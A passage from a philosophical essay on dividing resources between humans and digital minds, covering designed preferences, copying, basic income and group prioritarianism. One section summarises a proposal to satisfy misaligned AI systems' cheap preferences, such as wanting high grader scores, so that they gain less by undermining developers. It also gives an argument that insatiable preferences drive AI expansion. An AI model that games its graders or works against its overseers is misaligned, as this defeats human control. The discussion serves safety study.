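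Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, disagree. They describe a talking cow that walks up to a restaurant table, recommends its own rump and is offended when a diner orders salad. The cow has the same moral status as the diners and gets what it wants by being eaten, but it values its life less than somebody's dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its creators for giving it so little self-respect. Another example is a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, who wants only to please his owner. They predict that in an emergency the owner will get the medical care and the place in the bomb shelter. Part of their worry is that Robo-Jeeves would make do with a very small share of resources.

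Schwitzgebel and Garza's hardest case is a conscious probe that its makers build to dive into the Sun for science. It dies in ecstasy. A second probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other careers and chooses the same mission for the same reasons. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second probe's choice is more its own. They conclude that any AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should have time to explore other values and perhaps change its mind.

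In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) objects to creating willing servants, even ones who are happy, free to leave and in no danger. Every desire they have depends on somebody else's. For example, they want to vacuum because a human wants a clean room. Bales argues that creating them would impair their autonomy, which is a strong reason not to do it, though other reasons could outweigh it. One reply is that the servants have no complaint, because they would otherwise never have existed. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who thinks his wife should eat something healthier may wrong her by changing her restaurant order while she is away from the table, even if she ends up no worse off.

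A button mind's desire need not depend on anyone else's desires, and Bales doubts that merely choosing a being's desires for it is wrong. But he thinks a being's autonomy also suffers when it has its desires because they serve its creator's interests, whatever the desires are about. If a company made its digital workers want only a daily press of a button so that it never had to pay them, this would be wrong on Bales's view for much the same reason that creating servants is.

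Shulman and Bostrom discuss whether humans may create digital minds that support human privileges, and they give two replies to worries about designed preferences. The first is that a programmer may have no neutral default. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, but someone building a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and might as well choose ones with good consequences. The second is that a human engineered to want something might have other desires that stay suppressed and thwarted, whereas a digital mind could be more unified and have no such desires.

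Bales already accepts that choosing a mind's preferences can't be wrong in itself, which is all the first reply shows. He objects to the reason for the choice, and the lack of a default does not excuse a company that chooses whatever is cheapest for itself. The second reply is a better answer to the worry about hidden needs, because a unified mind is not like Sen's hungry man. But Bales thinks a servant's lack of contrary desires makes the design worse, since even the most deferential human has some desires of their own. Shulman and Bostrom consider the same lack of contrary desires, which counts for the design if the main concern is frustration and against it if the main concern is independence.

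Bostrom and Shulman raise some of these worries in a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They still hold that giving AI systems specific motivations is not generally wrong. But they do not think consent reliably protects a mind engineered to consent, and they warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass". They would also avoid creating a miserable mind even if it would approve of having been created.

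None of this settles how large a share a button mind should get once it exists. Bales deliberately sets aside the treatment of existing servants. Extra resources would be useless to a mind that wants only its button, so if its makers owe it something, they probably owe it the chance to discover other things worth wanting. It might then need more resources to be satisfied, as Jude did when he read Hemingway.

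### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers. They asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Participants then estimated what share of digital minds' total welfare, ten years later, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%.

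The sceptics thought such minds would be hard to build so soon and that companies would have little commercial reason to try. Some suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, and some doubted that "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything. On the other side, participants said that faster hardware could pack more experience into each hour, that welfare has no obvious upper limit, and that utilitarians might build such minds on purpose. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, which if anything makes the low median more striking.

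But the survey question was about how much welfare one mind could have, not how few resources it would need. Participants were also told to ignore minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human, which might exclude button minds. The survey therefore gives little evidence about preferences that are easy to satisfy. It does suggest that the number of digital minds may matter sooner than individual minds with enormous capacity for welfare, since the median forecasts implied that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind.

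### Satisfying AI systems' cheap preferences

People may have reasons to satisfy an AI system's preferences when they are easy to satisfy, even if its welfare doesn't matter. In 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposed that developers consider doing so when training has given a system preferences they did not intend. For example, a system might want high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could give it high scores as long as they had not caught it behaving dangerously and it remained useful.

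The proposal opens with seven reasons. The last is that developers might have moral obligations to the system, and the others are largely prudential. A system that already has what it wants gains less by undermining its developers, has more to lose if they catch it, and may be more willing to reveal its preferences. The essay compares such preferences to hunger, which is harmless in itself, though most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. It also acknowledges that a satisfied system might try less hard, that one that also had dangerous ambitions would be freer to concentrate on them, and that the approach would not contain systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

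The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more pessimistic. Its page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that one insatiable preference is enough to make a whole set of preferences insatiable. People want only so much oxygen, but someone who also wants to improve the world will always have a use for more resources. Even an AI that only wanted a certain car to be red could spend endless resources making sure that it was red and that nobody repainted it.

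On this argument, the two original examples are not equally certain to stay easy to satisfy. Once someone has pressed the button, nobody can undo it, and the mind could only spend resources on becoming surer that it had happened. But if the other mind wants there always to be at least fourteen stars, satisfying it could take a great deal of resources, because the stars will eventually burn out.

The argument is about what a mind would try to get, which can differ from what it ought to get. Suppose the button mind also has an insatiable preference that gives it half a unit of welfare for each further unit of resources. Maximizing total welfare would still mean giving it 1 unit and A 109, because A would get more welfare from the other 109. But the button mind would now want all 110.

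Redwood Research accepts that satisfying a system's cheap preferences does nothing about its expensive ones. The proposal is mainly for systems whose cheap preferences are the main way they depart from what their developers intended, and which cannot yet overpower those developers. Such systems may be uncommon if, as *If Anyone Builds It* argues, the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one of them has no limit.

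## Dividing a fixed fund between humans and digital minds

Compared with a digital mind that can live well on very little, every human has expensive needs. People need food, housing and medicine, and they did not choose these needs. Dworkin and Cohen asked what society owes to a few people whose tastes cost more than everyone else's. If digital minds had a claim on the same resources, all humans would be in the position of those few. Shulman and Bostrom cite neither philosopher, so the comparison to expensive tastes is an inference from their examples.

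On Cohen's view, humans would have a good case for extra help because they are not responsible for what it costs to keep them alive. Dworkin might treat a body that is very expensive to run as a kind of handicap. But neither was considering claimants who could multiply within hours.

### The basic income

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a tax-funded universal basic income for people whom AI has put out of work. Digital minds might need the money too. If firms keep making them for as long as they earn more than they cost, wages could fall to just the cost of running a digital mind. That might be too little to support humans, or older digital minds that cost more to run.

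Suppose a fund pays out 1,000 units a year. It has to support nine humans, who each need 100 units to survive, and one digital mind, which needs 1. An equal share is 100 units, so everyone can live. Then someone makes 990 copies of the digital mind. An equal share is now 1 unit, so the humans starve.

To compare the rules, let a claimant's welfare be their share divided by what they need to survive. A claimant whose welfare is below 1 does not have enough to survive.

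| Rule | Each human's units before copying | The digital mind's units before copying | Each human's units after copying | Each digital mind's units after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of resources | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Equality of welfare | 111 | 1.11 | 53 | 0.53 |
| Greatest total | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.01 on average |

Equality of welfare always gives a human 100 times as much as a digital mind. A fund of 1,000 units can support 9 humans, who need 100 units each, and 100 digital minds, who need 1 unit each. One more digital mind pushes everybody below subsistence. With 991 digital minds, the group needs 1,891 units, so each member gets about 53 per cent of what they need. Equality of welfare protects individuals who need more resources, but it doesn't protect them from growth in the number of digital minds. Maximising total welfare gives the humans nothing even before the copying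 starts.

Dworkin's hypothetical insurance market has the same problem. Suppose the claimants had to choose their cover before knowing whether they would be human or digital. With ten claimants, nine of them human, they would all insure, since keeping everyone alive costs only 901 units. With 1,000 claimants, still nine of them human, each has 1 unit to spend and a 0.9 per cent chance of being human. Covering the humans would cost each claimant 0.9 units, and a digital mind cannot live on the remaining 0.1, so anyone who mainly wanted to survive would decline the cover.

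Shulman and Bostrom also mention an unequal stipend, rationed on what they call an "equal-benefits basis". Despite its name, this rule does nearly the opposite of equalizing welfare. Because it counts a year of life as equally valuable whoever gets it, it funds years where they are cheapest, giving a digital mind a year rather than a human a day. In the example, it would pay the 991 digital minds first and leave 9 units for the nine humans.

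*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that a state can pay humans more without discriminating against anyone. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this unfair to those who don't qualify. This is right, and it answers the worry that fairness requires equal stipends. But a fund of 1,000 units still can't cover needs of 1,891. The humans also couldn't rely on voting to secure higher payments, since they would have only 9 of the 1,000 votes.

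### Who pays for the copies?

The humans can fairly complain that they did not make the copies. Just as Louis chose his expensive taste, whoever made the copies chose to create 990 new claims on the fund, so perhaps that person should pay for them.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They think societies would probably restrict reproduction, because otherwise a few people who couldn't support their children could bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. People who duplicated themselves might have to share their vote with their duplicates. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

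In the example, a quota of 99 copies would leave just enough for everyone. A bond would allow more copies if their maker could afford them. The original digital mind could pay for 99 copies itself, because it needs only 1 of its 100 units.

Political philosophers already disagree about who should pay for ordinary children. Casal and Williams (2004) discuss the question within Dworkin's theory in *Equality of resources and procreative justice*. They are among the defenders of Parental Provision, their name for the view that parents should bear the cost when their children would otherwise leave other people with less.

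Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, illustrates the view with two people who have 30 units each, one of whom has a child. If everyone shares the cost, all three end up with 20 units, and a grandchild would reduce each share to 15. Under Parental Provision, the childless person keeps 30 and the parent gives all 30 to the child. Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne defend this result, though it looks extreme. They argue that someone who uses up 20 of his 30 units can't then demand an equal share of what is left, and that it is just as implausible for him to demand a new equal share because he has had a child.

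How many copies a digital mind can make depends on what it owes each one. If every copy is entitled to 100 units, the original would have to give up everything, including its own means of staying alive, to make just one. If it owes each copy only enough to live on, it can make 99. Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, argues that the only special duty procreators owe their offspring is to ensure that the offspring's lives are worth living. He adds that procreators owe it to other people to ensure that the offspring do not violate those people's rights or leave them worse off in what equality entitles them to or requires of them.

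This helps with expensive tastes that a maker has built in. Suppose a company gives a digital mind an expensive taste, so that it needs 50 units to be as well off as the others are on 1. The mind did not choose its taste, so Cohen would want to help it. Dworkin would not if the mind endorsed the taste, which the company could design it to do. Vallentyne's view suggests charging the company, because it has burdened the other claimants. That seems the best answer. Louis acquired his taste himself and had to live with it, but here the company chose the taste, so society can refuse to pay for it without penalising the mind. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI's original developer and whoever creates a particular copy must both consider its welfare.

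Olsaretti rejects Parental Provision for human children. In an ideally just society, Parental Provision would give each person a claim to a fair share only against their own parents, which abandons the egalitarian idea that citizens share one another's fate. It also treats wealth as a stock that existed before the children did. But most wealth comes from cooperation, which depends on people having children. Childless people gain from this, and Olsaretti thinks they have no right to complain that they would have gained more if others had had fewer children.

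How far Olsaretti's second objection applies to digital minds depends on where the fund comes from. If it consists of land or minerals, the humans can say that the copies are taking something that already existed. If it consists mainly of what digital minds produce, the humans are more like the childless people in Olsaretti's argument.

In *Parental justice*, Hodgson objects more generally that it is highly contentious to hold parents responsible for the costs of their children merely because they chose to have them, especially for choices of this kind. But a company's decision to run another thousand copies is much closer to an ordinary business decision, and it is easier to hold the company to the cost. In practice, though, companies go bankrupt. Defenders of Parental Provision can accept that other people must step in when parents cannot pay, because neglecting the children would be a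 greater injustice. The same would be true of abandoned copies, so there is good reason to collect the bond before anyone makes them.

### Is 0.01 per cent enough?

Shulman and Bostrom also compare three policies for dividing the resources of a far richer future. Policy A gives everything to humans, Policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and Policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

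Policy B has already caused alarm. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. But by utilitarian standards, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B if welfare rises in proportion to resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may also be more than 90 per cent as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would create enormous wealth.

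If they are right, both sides should prefer C to a coin toss between A and B, which would give each side an expected value of only about half that of its best outcome. Humans should hold out for A only if they are at least 90 per cent sure of getting it.

The 90 per cent figure needs an argument, and the same critic complains that Shulman and Bostrom do not spell one out. Policy C would be a disaster in a world as poor as the one in the example, because nine humans would share a tenth of a unit. The fund would have to be 9,000 times larger before 0.01 per cent of it would be enough to keep them alive.

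Beyond survival, whether humans keep 90 per cent of their welfare under policy C rather than A depends on how quickly extra resources stop mattering to them. Suppose human welfare is zero at some minimum level of resources and rises logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Policy C gives humans a ten-thousandth of what A does, which lowers their welfare by four of these steps. For that to be only a tenth of their welfare, A would have to give them forty steps, or 10<sup>40</sup> times the minimum. But if human welfare has a ceiling, C could pass 90 per cent with far fewer resources.

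So C does well by both standards only if humans, despite their expensive needs, have preferences that are close to satiable. The critic notes that Bostrom was less confident of this in an earlier paper, where he suggested that a technologically advanced society might find new, resource-intensive ways to make human lives much better.

Bostrom and Shulman later proposed several minimum shares for humans, and thought the case was weaker for the larger ones. They suggested that everyone should at least have a fantastically good life, and perhaps also a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for eight billion people comes to about 0.0008 per cent. The most generous proposal would give existing humanity control of a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. Utilitarians would then give up a thousand times as much as under C, although they don't mind where welfare is located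 and could take their share in distant galaxies.

### May humans favour humans?

With enough digital minds, even 0.01 per cent of the fund could give each human far more than each digital mind gets. Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to defend this inequality. Some theories treat justice as a bargain, and a bargain struck while humans were much more powerful would give them a large share. But the same reasoning would presumably favour digital minds if they became the stronger party.

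Humans might instead claim a right to favour their own species, much as states give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals, and they ask whether this one would be any better than a doctrine of racial supremacy. A milder version would favour members of our communities. Those members could easily include digital minds who work as advisers or assistants, and these minds might then have a stronger claim than humans on the other side of the world.

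As a check on such arguments, Shulman and Bostrom suggest two principles about beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

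These principles rule out less than their names suggest. The critic points out that someone who thinks only biological brains can be conscious could accept the substrate principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. Bostrom and Shulman stress that equal status does not always require equal treatment. A hospital may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient because she will benefit more, and parents may put their own children first. The law might also limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them.

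Shulman and Bostrom briefly mention a better defence of C. They note that people commonly think it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Humans could ask for help on this ground without claiming to matter more than anyone else. Their claim would be close to the blind child's in Dworkin's example of the will. This defence doesn't settle how much the majority should give up.

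### Group prioritarianism

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to work out an answer using welfare alone. Hong begins with an argument for replacing humanity. Suppose that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Replacing the human with the ten then seems to make the population better. Starting with 100 humans, we can repeat the swap until no humans are left. If each population is better than the one before, the population without humans is the best.

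Anyone who wants the greatest total welfare or the highest average has to accept each swap. The swap is also a large improvement on a typical prioritarian view, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off by taking the square root of each person's welfare before adding up. If the human has a welfare of 100, the swap replaces a value of 10 with ten values of 100, so the total rises a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold. Even if welfare above the best human level counted for nothing, the swap would still replace one good life with ten.

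A strict person-affecting view, on which a change makes the world better only if it makes somebody better off, blocks the argument. But Hong objects that the view makes the populations impossible to compare, so it cannot imply that replacing humanity would be worse.

Hong's solution is to give priority to groups. He asks the reader to imagine a choice between saving the habitat of 100 polar bears, who would each enjoy 5 units of welfare a year, and building a shopping mall that would give 1,000 humans an extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet many people would save the bears. Hong suggests that this is because a group's welfare matters more when the group has less of it. His formula for the value of a population is

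O = g(w<sub>s</sub>) + g(w<sub>h</sub>)

where w<sub>s</sub> is the total welfare of the super-beneficiaries, w<sub>h</sub> is the total welfare of the humans, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly.

Suppose super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and g is the square root. If humans get x per cent of resources and super-beneficiaries get y per cent, the best division maximises √x + √(1000y). One more unit of resources does equal good in either group when y is 1,000 times x, so humans should get about 0.1 per cent. With a 10,000-fold gap they should get 0.01 per cent, as in policy C. If g is a logarithm, the efficiency gap only adds a constant to the total, which doesn't affect the best division, so each group gets half.

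Since g applies to the welfare of whole groups, further copying does not reduce the humans' share, whereas under equality of welfare it would. But the size of that share depends almost entirely on g. The table applies three functions to the 1,000-unit fund, with a 100-fold efficiency gap. The last function is not Hong's, but it also rises more and more slowly.

| Function g | Humans' share of the fund | Units for each of 9 humans | Units for each of 991 digital minds |
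|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Logarithm | 50% | 56 | 0.50 |
| Minus one divided by welfare | 91% | 101 | 0.09 |

Only the last function keeps the humans alive, by leaving each digital mind with less than a tenth of what it needs. Protecting a small group can leave the members of a large one much worse off. In a similar case that Hong discusses, his view could favour adding one moderately happy member to a tiny royal family over doubling the welfare of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. He thinks a different measure of group welfare might avoid this result, but he is also willing to accept it for the sake of human survival.

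An obvious objection is that the theory depends on what counts as a group. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, or something like utilitarianism if humans and digital minds form a single group, and humanity loses its protection either way. Hong replies that the groups that matter are typically those that help to explain vast differences in welfare, such as humans and super-beneficiaries, but not people whose surnames begin with K. He does not offer a full theory of groups, and argues that nobody could construct one without relying on judgements about which distributions are better.

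That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it weakens the argument for a human share. People with expensive tastes also get less welfare from their resources, and if the gap were large enough, champagne drinkers would seem to count as a group with a claim to priority under Hong's test. He could answer that they obviously have no such claim, but then he would be using a judgement about who deserves extra resources to decide what counts as a group. Hong has given utilitarians who don't share his judgement about humans little reason to accept his groups.

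Digital minds might also belong to more than one group. Hong doubts that each new super-beneficiary could have its own group, because society would have to treat every group in a completely different way. But a group could instead include all digital minds of one kind. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If there were 100 such kinds and each counted as a group, humans would get about 1 per cent of the fund under the logarithm, instead of half.
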